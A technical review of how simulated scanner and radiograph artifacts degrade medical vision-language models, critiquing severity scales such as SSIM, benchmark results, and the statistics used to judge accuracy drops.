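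A 2D transform of a finished radiograph cannot reproduce the effect of rotating the patient, because each pixel records the total attenuation along one ray but not the depth at which it occurred. Two patients with nodules at different depths could have identical radiographs when positioned straight. Rotating the patients would shift the nodules by different amounts, but a 2D transform would change both images in the same way. A generative network could guess the depth, but it might invent or remove the lesion that the question is about.

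A CT volume contains depth information, so the tester can turn it by the chosen angle, add up the attenuation along each ray from a simulated X-ray source to the detector, and convert the totals to an image with normal chest X-ray contrast. *Oblique views of chest radiography from a designed rotation angle recommendation* describes chest-X-ray-like images made from CT scans at rotation steps of 5°. The researchers recorded the angle at which the edge of the heart met the edge of the spine, looking for oblique views in which a hidden lesion stands out better. Rotation can therefore reveal a lesion as well as hide one, and a test with CT projections should include both cases.

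Projections computed from CT are less sharp than real radiographs, and patients lie down for CT, usually with their arms raised. The baseline must therefore be the projection at 0°, not the patient's ordinary chest X-ray. If a model fails at 0°, the projections are too unfamiliar to it for the test. Questions about heart size and the width of the mediastinum are the most useful, because the CT volume shows the correct answer at every angle.

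### Breathing, scatter and grid lines

Movement during an exposure blurs the radiograph because it averages slightly displaced pictures, and longer exposures allow more blur. In a test with a chest phantom, Tsalafoutas and colleagues measured exposure times of 2 milliseconds at the standard setting and 13 milliseconds with an option that lengthens the exposure. A diaphragm moving at 20 mm per second would travel at most 0.26 mm in that time, about half a pixel in a picture 896 pixels wide. In their 2026 measurements with a weaker tube current and a 70 kV beam through aluminum, exposures lasted up to 100 milliseconds, long enough for the diaphragm to travel up to 2 mm, or about four pixels. A realistic simulation should blur only the moving parts and leave the spine sharp.

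A short exposure protects against movement, and the kind of streaks seen in CT come from reconstruction. Xu and colleagues, however, write that X-ray imaging is highly sensitive to small movements because it is instantaneous, and that movement can cause streaks. Their paper gives no formula for the simulation, so it is unclear what their "patient movement" images correspond to.

Scattered photons reach the detector from the wrong direction and lay a smooth haze over the picture. If $S$ is the scattered radiation at a point and $P$ the direct radiation, scatter multiplies the contrast of a small structure by

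$$\frac{1}{1+S/P}.$$

Equal amounts of scattered and unscattered photons halve the contrast. To simulate scatter, a tester can convert the image to photon counts, add a heavily blurred copy, and then sample the noise, since scattered photons add noise too. Simply lowering the contrast would fade all regions equally, while real scatter is worst behind thick tissue.

Many systems place a grid of thin lead strips in front of the detector to absorb scatter. The strips can leave fine lines on the image, and a misaligned grid can block radiation on one side. Shrinking the image may average out the lines or turn them into coarse stripes, depending on the resizing method, so testers also have to add simulated grid lines to the full-size image before shrinking it.

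### MRI transforms on chest X-rays

Cheng and colleagues applied the same five kinds of artifact to chest X-rays as to brain MRI. Two of them, TorchIO's motion and bias-field transforms, are based on MRI physics.

| Artifact | Nearest fault in a radiograph | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Underexposure | Gaussian noise has the same strength everywhere |
| Motion | None | Mixed k-space lines give ripples and ghosts, while real movement gives blur |
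| Bias field | Misaligned grid or uneven beam | The underexposed side gets no extra grain |
| Cropping | Lung partly outside the picture | Little |
| Rotation | Tilted detector or leaning patient | Organs keep their overlap |

The motion transform does not realistically simulate a patient moving or breathing during an X-ray, because X-ray machines don't record images line by line in k-space. At most, the result resembles an accidental double exposure. A drop in performance under this transform is evidence that unusual distortions affect the model, but hospitals shouldn't use that drop to estimate the effect of patient movement.

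The bias field is a better stand-in, because a misaligned grid does change brightness smoothly across the picture. But the grid multiplies the radiation, which after the logarithm adds to the gray level. The TorchIO transform multiplies the gray level itself, so black areas stay black however strong the field is.

### Noise brings BiomedCLIP down to chance

On the original chest X-rays, the models tested by Cheng and colleagues averaged 60.4% accuracy at telling healthy from diseased lungs. Weak artifacts lowered accuracy by 10.46% in relative terms, or about 6 percentage points, to roughly 54%. Guessing gives 50%, so the average had little room to fall further.

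BiomedCLIP started with the highest accuracy, 76.0%, but fell to 46.6% under weak noise. The 95% interval for the lower figure, 42.5% to 51.0%, includes chance. It is also narrower than the roughly ±7 points expected from 200 images if the model had made similar numbers of errors on healthy and diseased cases. The reported width is consistent with a model that gives the same answer for almost nine images out of ten.

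That answer was probably "diseased". Cheng and colleagues found that weak artifacts generally raised sensitivity on chest X-rays. They suggest that because healthy lungs are dark and disease often shows up as brighter patches, models can mistake artifacts that brighten the lungs for disease. The Claude models, for example, became more sensitive and less accurate. On brain MRI, noise seems to have made BiomedCLIP more likely to call scans normal, so the direction of the error depends on the type of image.

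This is strong evidence that noise can disable BiomedCLIP, but weak evidence about underexposure. Cheng and colleagues set the noise through TorchIO parameters, with no photon count, so it can't be matched to an exposure. Noise that still disrupts an image after it is shrunk to 224 pixels is probably far stronger than the noise from halving the exposure. Some of the drop may also occur because the COVID-19 X-rays came from a separate source, and noise can hide the fine film texture that identifies that source.

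When MedGemma reasoned step by step, its reasoning contradicted its conclusion on 20.4% of the original X-rays and on 42.7% of those with weak motion artifacts. Accuracy alone doesn't measure this, since the conclusion may still be right. The models flagged poor quality in an average of only 11.5% of chest X-rays with strong artifacts, though the prompt format has a large effect on their answers about chest X-rays.

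Tests of classifiers without a language model have simulated exposure more closely. *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applied photon noise and electronic noise separately, in graded steps. Classification of some diagnoses failed badly under photon noise, while others were more sensitive to electronic noise, and performance did not fall steadily as the noise increased. A VLM test with only one noise level and one disease label could easily miss these effects.

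### Patient movement has a small effect on most models

In RobustMed-Bench, patient movement reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on closed X-ray questions from 88.89% to 80.56%. The table adds results for the other four models, showing accuracy for closed questions and ROUGE-1 for open ones, with the drop in parentheses.

| Model | Closed, clean | Closed, movement | Open, clean | Open, movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
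| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.89 | 80.56 (8.33) | 53.68 | 47.83 (5.85) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.86 | 72.14 (5.72) | 47.33 | 42.48 (4.85) |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.57 | 66.43 (2.14) | 46.98 | 46.67 (0.31) |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.14 | 82.14 (0.00) | 82.17 | 76.97 (5.20) |
| InternVL3-9B | 72.14 | 72.86 (−0.72) | 37.08 | 35.25 (1.83) |

The percentages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are consistent with a set of 72 closed questions, so it would have lost six answers. Those for the other models are consistent with a set of 140, where GPT-5-mini lost three answers and InternVL3-9B gained one. Only the drops of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o-mini are large enough to deserve attention. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also fell from 78.35% to 72.24% on the multiple-choice X-ray questions from OmniMedVQA, so its weakness is probably real. Xu and colleagues conclude that movement had minimal impact on the open models, which doesn't match the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B,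 their main model.

A small drop in accuracy on degraded X-rays doesn't prove that a model is robust. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) masked the part of the X-ray that shows a finding, such as a collapsed lung, and checked whether the models still reported it. It also masked other regions for comparison. The models often kept their answer even when the relevant region was hidden. Such a model will also keep its answer when the region is blurred. Testers can run the same check on their own questions and measure the drop only on those where masking the finding changes the answer.

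MedFM-Robust simulates scatter, exposure changes and grid patterns. Cui and colleagues report that X-ray artifacts had a "moderate impact" on question answering, but they give no separate figure for each. The largest drops, about 8 points, came from motion blur and Gaussian blur, so the X-ray artifacts presumably caused smaller drops. The paper has no equation for the exposure change. Testers who want to use it would need to check the published code for photon noise, because without that noise the change imitates badly exposed film rather than an image from a digital detector.

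None of these tests includes patient rotation, since the "object rotation" used by Liu and colleagues is in-plane. *CheXthought* (2026) used blur and low resolution on 300 chest X-rays to test whether models detect that poor image quality affects their reasoning.

### How often the faults occur

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes a quality-control program built with the largest collection, 21,862 radiographs from 39 centers in seven countries, one per patient. In testing, the program cropped 57.2% of the radiographs, and about nine in ten had text or other markings. A model can use such markings to guess the diagnosis, because a label such as "portable" suggests a patient too ill to stand. Noise that makes the label unreadable could then lower accuracy without hiding anything in the lungs. Removing text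 and borders before adding artifacts prevents this.

The article gives no rate for patient rotation or underexposure, so those rates have to come from smaller studies. *The impact of technical factors on the chest radiographic findings* studied COVID-19 patients, *Technical Quality and Diagnostic Impact of Chest X-rays in Tuberculosis Screening* covered five Saudi clinics, and *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* rated images from a German study. *Call to Action* looked at X-rays from portable machines.

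| Group | X-rays | Patient rotated | Poor inspiration | Exposure fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 patients | 100 | 80% | 41% | 52% |
| Saudi tuberculosis screening | 250 | 15% | 15% | 26% (overexposed) |
| German study | 499 | 3.0% | 2.0% | Not listed |
| Portable X-rays | 500 | At least 34% | Not listed | Not listed |

The rates differ partly because the readers used different criteria. For instance, the German readers recorded rotation only when it lowered image quality, while the COVID-19 study counted any rotation. The patients also differed. Most of the COVID-19 patients sat or lay down for the X-ray, and only 8% stood facing the detector. A hospital that wants to use a model mainly on bedside X-rays should treat patient rotation as a normal condition.

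In the COVID-19 study, 39 X-rays were overpenetrated and 13 were underpenetrated. Readers judge penetration by how dark or pale the dense parts look, which depends on tube voltage and image processing as well as dose. Changes in brightness and contrast imitate these faults reasonably well, though they don't imitate photon noise.

Movement appeared in 2% of the Saudi X-rays. Poor inspiration was far more common, and none of the VLM tests simulates it. When a patient doesn't breathe in fully, the diaphragm sits higher and the vessels at the base of the lungs look crowded, which can mimic pneumonia or hide it. *Suboptimal Chest Radiography and Artificial Intelligence* shows other faults missing from the tests, such as a chin or a necklace over the lungs.

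Rejected X-rays can be used to test all of these without simulation. Staff usually take another image within minutes, which gives a real pair, as with repeated MRI scans. *Image Reject Patterns in Computed Radiography* reports that staff in a Ghanaian department rejected 180 of 1,422 chest images. Many such images should still be readable. *AAPM task group report 305*, from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, cites a study in which 93.1% of rejected chest X-rays contained enough diagnostic information. A hospital that keeps its rejects could collect a hundred pairs, and a radiologist could sort them by fault and remove the unreadable ones.

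## Setting severity and comparing artifacts with generic noise

Every simulated artifact has at least one setting that controls its strength, such as the photon count in CT or the angle of a head movement in MRI. Almost any artifact will make a model fail if it is strong enough, so a drop in accuracy means little unless the tester also reports the strength. This matters even more when comparing two artifacts, because severe ghosting will look more harmful than mild blur whatever the model's real weaknesses are.

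### Fixed settings

Cheng and colleagues chose TorchIO parameters in advance for a weak and a strong version of each artifact. By their definition, a weak artifact partly obscures the image but leaves it interpretable, while a strong one makes a reliable diagnosis impossible. They do not report measuring whether the images fit these definitions, and list this as a limitation. They suggest that future tests quantify how much the weak images differ from the originals.

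Fixed settings are easy to repeat. A hospital can also compare a physical setting, such as radiation dose, with the one it uses. But the same setting affects images unequally. Cutting the dose to a quarter of the usual level may barely affect a scan of a thin patient's chest but cover a scan of a heavy patient's pelvis with streaks. Fixed settings also give no common scale, so nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether a 4° head rotation is as severe as cutting the dose to a quarter.

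### Similarity targets

Cui and colleagues put all their perturbations on one scale with SSIM, the structural similarity index. SSIM compares an original image $x$ with an altered image $y$ in small windows, often 11 pixels wide. For each window it gives

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}.$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the average gray levels in the window, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are the variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance. The factors with $\mu$ compare brightness, and those with $\sigma$ compare contrast and pattern. The constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit pictures, keep the fraction stable in dark or uniform areas. The score for the whole picture is the average over all windows.

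Level 1 covers SSIM values from 0.90 to 0.98, Level 2 from 0.80 to 0.89, Level 3 from 0.70 to 0.79, Level 4 from 0.60 to 0.69 and Level 5 from 0.50 to 0.59. Cui and colleagues use a binary search to find the setting that produces a given level. For blur, the program would start with a range of widths, try the middle one and compute SSIM. If the picture is still too similar to the original, the program continues in the stronger half of the range, and if it is too different, in the weaker half. It repeats this until SSIM falls within the target level. The method requires SSIM to fall steadily as the setting increases. For a random artifact, the program also has to keep the random pattern fixed during the search.

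Some perturbations never reach Level 5, so the program stops after a maximum number of attempts. This can distort comparisons of averages. Suppose two perturbations would each lower a model's score by 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11 points at Levels 1 to 5. If one reaches all five levels, its average drop is 5.0 points. If the other reaches only Level 3, its average is 2.3 and it looks less than half as harmful. Comparisons should therefore use only the levels that both perturbations reach.

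### Where SSIM misleads

An example from two of SSIM's developers shows how unevenly SSIM treats different changes to an image. In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) altered one photograph of Einstein in several ways. The first six changes in the table have almost the same squared error (the average squared difference between pixels).

| Change | Squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Brighter overall | 309 | 0.987 |
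| Contrast stretch | 306 | 0.928 |
| Impulse noise | 313 | 0.730 |
| Blur | 308 | 0.641 |
| JPEG compression | 309 | 0.580 |
| Gaussian noise | 309 | 0.576 |
| Small rotation | 577 to 590 | 0.55 |
| Small sideways shift | 871 to 873 | 0.40 |

Wang and Bovik call the loss of visible quality from such small geometric changes negligible. But on Cui and colleagues' scale, the rotation would be Level 5, one level worse than the blur, and the shift would be too severe for any level. SSIM drops this much because it compares pixels at the same position. A 3° rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the center by about 5 pixels, so thin edges no longer line up between the two images. An in-plane rotation of a chest X-ray can therefore lower SSIM sharply without hiding any finding. MedFM-Robust includes rotation, scaling and shifts, so even its highest level for these may not hinder a radiologist.

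SSIM can also rate a harmful artifact as mild, which is the more dangerous error. Suppose a faint streak hides a lesion 40 pixels wide in a CT slice of 512 × 512 pixels. Even if SSIM fell to zero throughout the 40 × 40 area and stayed at 1 elsewhere, the average over the slice would still be about 0.994. That is above the upper limit of Level 1, so the slice would count as practically undamaged. In the CT simulations by Chen and colleagues, titanium streaks likewise lowered SSIM far less than half-dose noise did, although the typical error in HU was similar.

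Black backgrounds also cause a problem when a tester uses SSIM to compare artifacts with noise. Suppose half of a brain MRI picture is black. A bias field leaves the background black, so an SSIM of 0.77 for the whole picture means 0.54 within the head. Gaussian noise also changes the background, where SSIM is very sensitive. Noise with a standard deviation of only 5 gray levels out of 255 lowers the background SSIM to about 0.54, which brings the whole picture to 0.77 even if the head is unchanged. A tester who matched the two by SSIM would therefore be comparing a heavy bias field with almost invisible noise.

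These problems have simple remedies:

- Set rotations and shifts in degrees and millimeters, or undo the movement before computing SSIM.
- Compute SSIM only within the body, and separately around the lesion if someone has outlined it.
- Compute it at the size the model receives, because shrinking a picture averages out noise.

A variant called complex wavelet SSIM tolerates small movements. In the Einstein example it gives about 0.92 for the rotations and 0.93 for the shifts, but 0.81 for Gaussian noise and 0.60 for blur. It still averages over the whole picture, so it would also miss the streak across the lesion.

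### Radiologists' thresholds

Liu and colleagues showed three radiologists each degradation over a continuous range of strengths. The radiologists marked the highest strength that left diagnostic features intact, which became L1, and the strength at which diagnosis became difficult but was still feasible, which became L2. This method comes closest to controlling what a test needs to control, which is how much the degradation interferes with diagnosis. For example, a radiologist will not call a slightly tilted X-ray severely degraded, but will object to a small streak if it covers the lesion.

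But each threshold applies to a whole type of degradation, and difficulty also depends on the image and the question. Noise that hides a small lung nodule may leave a large fluid collection easy to see. Later review of the individual pairs removed some bad cases, but a pair that passed could still be much easier or harder than another at the same level. Liu and colleagues also give no figure for how closely the three radiologists agreed.

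A tester with access to radiologists can set severity levels more exactly by having them answer the test questions on the degraded images before they see the clean ones. If two radiologists each read 100 degraded images at three strengths, the tester can define a level by their accuracy, for example as the strength at which it falls by 5 percentage points. The tester can also use the same data to compare the radiologists' drop in accuracy with the model's.

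It makes sense to combine the three methods by starting from physical settings that occur in the hospital, reporting SSIM within the body for comparison with other tests, and having radiologists check that the questions are still answerable.

### Do scanner artifacts do more harm than generic corruptions?

Simulating a scanner artifact takes more work than adding noise to a finished image. Liu and colleagues conclude that scanner artifacts also harm models more, which would easily justify the extra work. The table gives the drop for each of their five categories, averaged across 40 models and both severity levels.

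| Category | Drop in points | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | 5.4 | CT with missing angles (54%), MRI artifacts (37%), faults in tissue slides (9%) |
| Motion | 4.6 | In-plane rotation (91%), shifts (9%) |
| Noise | 3.2 | Gaussian noise (71%), low-dose CT (29%) |
| Resolution and blur | 3.0 | Low resolution (46%), motion blur (43%), other (12%) |
| Intensity | 2.0 | Brightness, exposure, contrast |

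The categories mix scanner artifacts with generic corruptions, since low-dose CT counts as noise and the motion category contains only changes to the finished image. Motion lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, more than noise or blur did, although it mostly involved rotating the image, which destroys almost no information. The table therefore supports only the narrower claim that one mixed group of CT, MRI and slide artifacts caused the largest average drop at the chosen strengths.

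Liu and colleagues suggest that models do badly on these artifacts because the ordinary photographs used in training don't contain them. If so, we might expect models with medical training to do better, but artifacts lowered their scores by 5.5 points, compared with 5.3 for general open models and 5.4 for commercial ones. These results don't support the explanation, but they don't refute it either, since medical training sets may also contain few degraded scans.

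Cui and colleagues found a different order. In question answering without fine-tuning, motion blur and Gaussian blur did the most harm, about 8 points each, while perturbations specific to a type of medical image had a moderate effect. For segmentation, 9 of the 15 worst perturbations were specific to an image type, which they take as a sign that standard robustness tests may underestimate the risks.

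The 9 out of 15 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the segmentation tests used only 19 perturbations. If 11 of those were specific to an image type, about 9 would be among the 15 worst by chance.

The overall finding comes largely from retinal images. For outlining both the optic disc and the optic cup in these images, the specific perturbations did more harm in all 11 combinations of network and training method. They did more harm in 6 of 11 for skin lesions and in only 1 of 11 for endoscopy. Brain MRI, the only radiology dataset, had the opposite result, as described earlier.

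Cheng and colleagues provide another counterexample, in which generic random noise reduced accuracy more than the other artifacts they tested, especially on chest X-rays. But such noise is also fairly realistic on MRI scans.

### How the disagreement could arise

The tests matched strength in different ways, and this alone could reverse the ranking of blur and noise. In Wang and Bovik's example, blur lowered SSIM less than Gaussian noise did at equal squared error. Matching their SSIM instead requires more blur or less noise, which may partly explain why blur came out worst in MedFM-Robust. In MedQ-Deg, the radiologists would have stopped increasing the blur once diagnosis became difficult, whatever the SSIM.

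How much an artifact harms a model also depends on the task. A bias field can mislead a network that outlines tissue by its brightness, yet leave a large tumor easy to name. Using the same perturbations, Cui and colleagues found that compression (32.9 points) and Gaussian noise (32.6 points), rather than blur, did the most harm when models had to draw a box around a structure. These models had also been fine-tuned, so the task may not be the only cause of the different order.

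A third difficulty is that the categories in MedQ-Deg cover different types of images. Only CT, MRI and tissue slides can get artifacts in the first category, while blur and noise are also applied to ultrasound, skin and endoscopy images. The category averages therefore can't rule out the possibility that the models are more fragile on CT than on skin photographs, whatever the degradation. Comparing low-dose noise with Gaussian noise on the same CT questions could rule it out, but Liu and colleagues report no numbers for that comparison.

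So far, nobody has shown that scanner artifacts as a class harm VLMs more than generic corruptions of equal strength. They are still worth simulating because generic corruptions are a poor substitute. Tests disagree so much about which corruptions do the most harm that a model's performance drop under blur is not a safe estimate of its drop under ghosting.

### How well severity predicts difficulty

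A large test on general images shows why one corruption's severity label is a poor guide to another's. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of corruption to two sets of questions. It used 42 of them at low, medium and high severity, and the other seven, such as flipping the picture, at a single strength. Its main averages cover nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

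On MMBench, a set of questions that depend strongly on the image, a severe reduction in brightness lowered scores by 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, lowered them by 8.1. Glass blur did less harm as it got stronger, with the Qwen3-VL models losing 7.0 points at low severity and 4.1 at high. Turning the image upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at high severity. The largest drop for a single model, 34 points, came from a resampling operation.

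Saxena and colleagues suggest that the image encoder is responsible. Most VLMs divide an image into small patches. Scrambling or resampling changes the fine structure within each patch, while dimming changes all patches in the same way and leaves their structure intact. They did not test this explanation directly.

*VLM-RobustBench* concludes that visual severity is a weak predictor of difficulty, and a later version with 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini, repeats the conclusion. This is well supported for comparisons between different corruptions but less convincing for different strengths of the same corruption. On MMBench, 7% of the combinations of model and corruption lost more than 3 points at low severity, 18% at medium and 45% at high. So making a given corruption stronger usually makes the questions harder, though glass blur is an exception.

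One of their measures exaggerates the mismatch. It counts a violation whenever the drop at one severity level is larger than the drop at the next, however small the difference, so a single answer among the 869 MMBench questions can be enough. If a corruption has no real effect, its three drops fall in random order, and five of the six possible orders count as violations. Many mild corruptions were nearly harmless, so such violations are to be expected. Fixed random seeds make the results repeatable, but the results still depend on which questions happen to be in the sample.

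The type of question also changed the results. On MMMU-Pro, a set that asks for more specialist knowledge and reasoning, inverting the colors cost 1.4 points, compared with 10.1 on MMBench. Models can answer more of the MMMU-Pro questions without looking at the image. To correct for this, Saxena and colleagues divide the drop by the benefit of having the image at all:

$$\text{relative corruption error}=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{corrupted}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{no image}}}\times 100\%,$$

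where $A$ is accuracy. Strong resampling cost about 31 points on MMBench and only 9 on MMMU-Pro. As a share of the benefit from the image, however, it cost 66% and 73%. By this measure, the corruption was about equally destructive on both sets.

Medical tests would benefit from the same correction, since models can also guess some of their answers from the text. The ratio becomes unreliable when the image adds little to accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, the image improved Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by only 7.1 points, so chance differences of a point or two change the ratio considerably.

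### "Cliff" and "collapse"

In MedQ-Deg, the average model's accuracy was 61.5% on clean images. It dropped by 1.2 points at L1 and by 5.8 points at L2, to 55.7%. The largest drop for any model was 8.6 points. The average drop over both levels was 3.6 points when averaged over degradation categories and 3.0 when averaged over clinical tasks. Liu and colleagues describe a "cliff effect", with models fairly stable up to L1 and a "catastrophic collapse" beyond it, but "collapse" is too strong a word for these averages.

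The loss is somewhat more serious than it appears because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If guessing alone would score 25%, the average fell from 36.5 points above chance to 30.7, a loss of about one sixth. One extra error in every 17 scans would also matter in a hospital. An average can also hide a much larger drop for one artifact, as with aliasing in the MRI tests by Xu and colleagues.

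The evidence for a cliff is also weak. Accuracy fell more between L1 and L2 than between the clean images and L1, but the steps are not equal. L1 by definition leaves the diagnostic features intact, so a small drop is expected there. The physical change from L1 to L2 may be several times larger than the change from clean to L1, in which case a steady decline would produce the same three averages. A tester looking for a cliff should plot accuracy against a physical quantity, such as dose, at eight or more strengths.

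In MedFM-Robust, by Cui and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell 36.1 points from 67.0% on clean images. In MedQ-Deg, it started at 67.4% and lost only 5.4 points at L2. Stronger degradation in MedFM-Robust probably does not explain the difference, because GPT-4o-mini lost about 6 points in both tests. A more likely cause seems to be something specific to Gemini in the MedFM-Robust run, such as refusals or answers that the scoring program could not read.

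The figure is also hard to reconcile with the 8 points that Cui and colleagues report for the most damaging perturbations. Gemini's loss alone would add 7.2 points to a five-model average, and the losses of GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma would bring it above 9. Either the result for blur leaves Gemini out, or the 36.1 points come from only some of the perturbations or levels. Until someone repeats the test and inspects the answers, a hospital shouldn't use this number to judge how well Gemini reads degraded scans.

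### A fairer comparison

A tester can compare artifacts with generic noise directly by applying each to the same images and asking the model the same questions. Low-dose noise added to the sinogram pairs naturally with Gaussian noise added to the finished slice, and MRI motion pairs with blur. The tester can first set the strengths in each pair so that radiologists are equally accurate on both versions, then repeat the comparison with strengths matched by SSIM measured within the body. If the artifact harms the model's performance more both times, the result probably doesn't depend on how the tester defined strength.

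The simulation can also reduce accuracy even without the artifact. Projecting a CT slice into a sinogram and reconstructing it resamples the image, and resampling was the most damaging corruption in VLM-RobustBench. The tester should therefore run each image through the whole simulation with the artifact turned off and use the result as the baseline. If accuracy on these baseline images is well below accuracy on the originals, the simulation needs to be fixed before the test.

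Detecting a small difference in accuracy between two kinds of degradation takes many questions. If a model gets exactly one of the two degraded versions right on 15% of the questions, the tester needs about 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. MedFM-Robust has 500 samples spread over eight image types, so a test would usually miss a difference of that size within one type.

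A hospital needs to know how artifacts affect accuracy at the strengths and rates that occur in its own scans, so it may not need to test them at equal strength. If low-dose noise lowers accuracy by 2 points on the 30% of scans it affects, and metal streaks lower it by 15 points on 2% of scans, overall accuracy falls by 0.6 points from the noise and 0.3 points from the streaks. The noise causes the larger overall drop, but patients with implants face a much higher risk of a wrong answer, so the hospital should report both the drop on affected scans and the drop overall.

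## Scoring answers to questions

Two tests that use closed questions can show the same drop in accuracy but provide very different amounts of evidence, even though each answer is either right or wrong.

### Lost and gained answers

Suppose a model answers 200 questions on clean images and then on degraded versions of the same images, and gets 10 fewer right the second time. The drop is 5 points. Whether chance could explain it depends on how many answers changed. Let $b$ be the number of lost answers, which were right on the clean image and wrong on the degraded one, and let $c$ be the number of gained answers, which went the other way. McNemar's test uses only these two numbers:

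$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

If the artifact has no real effect, a changed answer is as likely to be a gain as a loss, and $\chi^2$ exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

| Lost | Gained | Net loss | $\chi^2$ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 2.00 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 2 | 10 | 7.14 | 0.008 |

Only the first result is compatible with chance. For small counts, an exact version of the test is safer. It treats each changed answer as a coin toss and gives p-values of 0.20 and 0.013 here.

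Gained answers also matter when accuracy stays the same. If a model loses 30 correct answers and gains 30, its accuracy doesn't drop, but the artifact has changed its answer for 30% of the patients.

The number of questions a test needs also depends on how many answers change. For an 80% chance of detecting a true drop $\delta$ at the 5% level, it is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2},$$

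where $d$ is the share of questions that change between right and wrong.

| Share that changes | 3-point drop | 5-point drop | 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 310 | 80 |
| 15% | 1,300 | 470 | 120 |
| 25% | 2,200 | 790 | 200 |

Detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 65% takes about 1,400 images per condition if the clean and degraded conditions use different images. Testing clean and degraded versions of the same images takes far fewer, because each image's difficulty then affects both scores equally.

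Some answers change between runs even when the image has no artifact. Liu and colleagues ran all models at temperature 1.0, where a model picks its words partly at random. Cheng and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for GPT-4o and Claude, which removes most of this randomness. A tester who can't set the temperature to 0 should run the clean images twice and count how many answers change.

Liu and colleagues asked each question three times to measure accuracy, and degraded each image in up to three ways at two strengths. Treating all the resulting answers as independent would make the sample look far larger than it is. The unit of analysis should be the question, or the patient if several images come from one person.

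McNemar's test doesn't apply to open questions scored with ROUGE, because it requires answers marked right or wrong. The tester can instead subtract the two scores for each question and put a confidence interval on the average difference. Drops in different word-matching scores are hard to compare. In the test by Xu and colleagues, aliasing lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's ROUGE-1 by 27.59 points and its BLEU by only 4.85, but BLEU started at 8.07, so both scores fell by 60%. Wrong answers can also earn partial credit. If the correct answer is "left lung", the answer "right lung" gets half the available ROUGE-1 score.

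### Working back from percentages to counts

Papers often publish only percentages, but a reader can usually recover the counts when the test is small. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's four percentages on closed MRI questions in RobustMed-Bench are all consistent with a total of 61 questions.

| Images | Accuracy | Correct out of 61 | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.05% | 47 | |
| Motion | 70.49% | 43 | 4 |
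| Aliasing | 54.10% | 33 | 14 |
| Banding | 75.41% | 46 | 1 |

I reconstructed these counts because Xu and colleagues don't give them. A set of 122 questions would fit equally well, with every count doubled. The other models' scores do require 122, because GPT-4o-mini's 74.59% is 91 out of 122 and matches no whole number out of 61. The loss under banding is therefore one or two questions, which is no evidence of an effect.

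With 61 questions, the motion result can't reach significance either. Even if the model lost four correct answers and gained none, the exact test would give p = 0.125. With 122 questions, significance would depend on how many correct answers the model gained. The aliasing result is much firmer. The model got only 14 of 61 questions wrong on clean images, so it could have gained at most 14 correct answers, which would mean it lost 28. Even in that worst case, p is about 0.03.

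### P-values that are probably too small

Cheng and colleagues mark the changes in their main chart as p < 0.001 unless they state otherwise, which is surprising for a test with 200 images per task.

They describe drawing 1,000 bootstrap samples for each result. A bootstrap sample is a random redraw of the same 200 images, in which some images appear several times and others not at all. They then ran a two-tailed t-test but don't specify whether it compared the individual answers or the 1,000 bootstrap accuracies. Using the bootstrap accuracies would be a mistake, because the t-test would treat 1,000 redraws of the same images as 1,000 independent measurements. For a model with 77% accuracy, a change of one answer in 200 would then give p < 0.001. Drawing 10,000 samples from the same 200 images would make p even smaller.

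The published results suggest that this is what happened. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained a net of about 17 correct answers on cropped brain scans. An ordinary t-test on the individual answers, ignoring the pairing, gives p of about 0.06. McNemar's test could give p < 0.001, but only if Claude lost no more than four answers that it had right on the clean scans. GPT-4o improved by at most 14 answers under a bias field, because no model exceeded 77.0% on the clean scans. To reach p < 0.001, it could have lost no more than two. Such one-sided changes are possible but would be odd, because the artifacts are supposed to make the images harder to read.

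BiomedCLIP's drop on chest X-rays with weak noise remains significant under a stricter test, because a net loss of 59 correct answers is significant regardless of how many answers changed in each direction. Its rise from 77.0% to 80.1% on noisy brain scans is not significant. The sensitivities imply that at least 40 answers changed, for a net gain of about six correct answers, so p is at least 0.34.

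The confidence intervals are more trustworthy than the p-values, although they don't match the description of the method either. Cheng and colleagues write that they divided the bootstrap standard deviation by 5, which would give BiomedCLIP's 77.0% a margin of error of only about 1 point. The published interval runs from 72.0% to 82.0%, which is about right for 200 images.

To use the bootstrap correctly, a tester subtracts the degraded score from the clean score within each redraw, using the same images for both. The middle 95% of these differences is the confidence interval for the drop, so no t-test is needed. The tester should choose the main comparisons in advance. Three tasks, three models and five artifacts make 45 comparisons, and about two would fall below p = 0.05 even if no artifact had any effect.

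### When a model favors one answer

In the study by Cheng and colleagues, Llama 3.2 labeled most cases as diseased, which kept its accuracy below 60% on all three main tasks. MedGemma labeled most cases as normal, which had a similar effect. When accuracy starts this low, a small drop on images with artifacts is not evidence of robustness.

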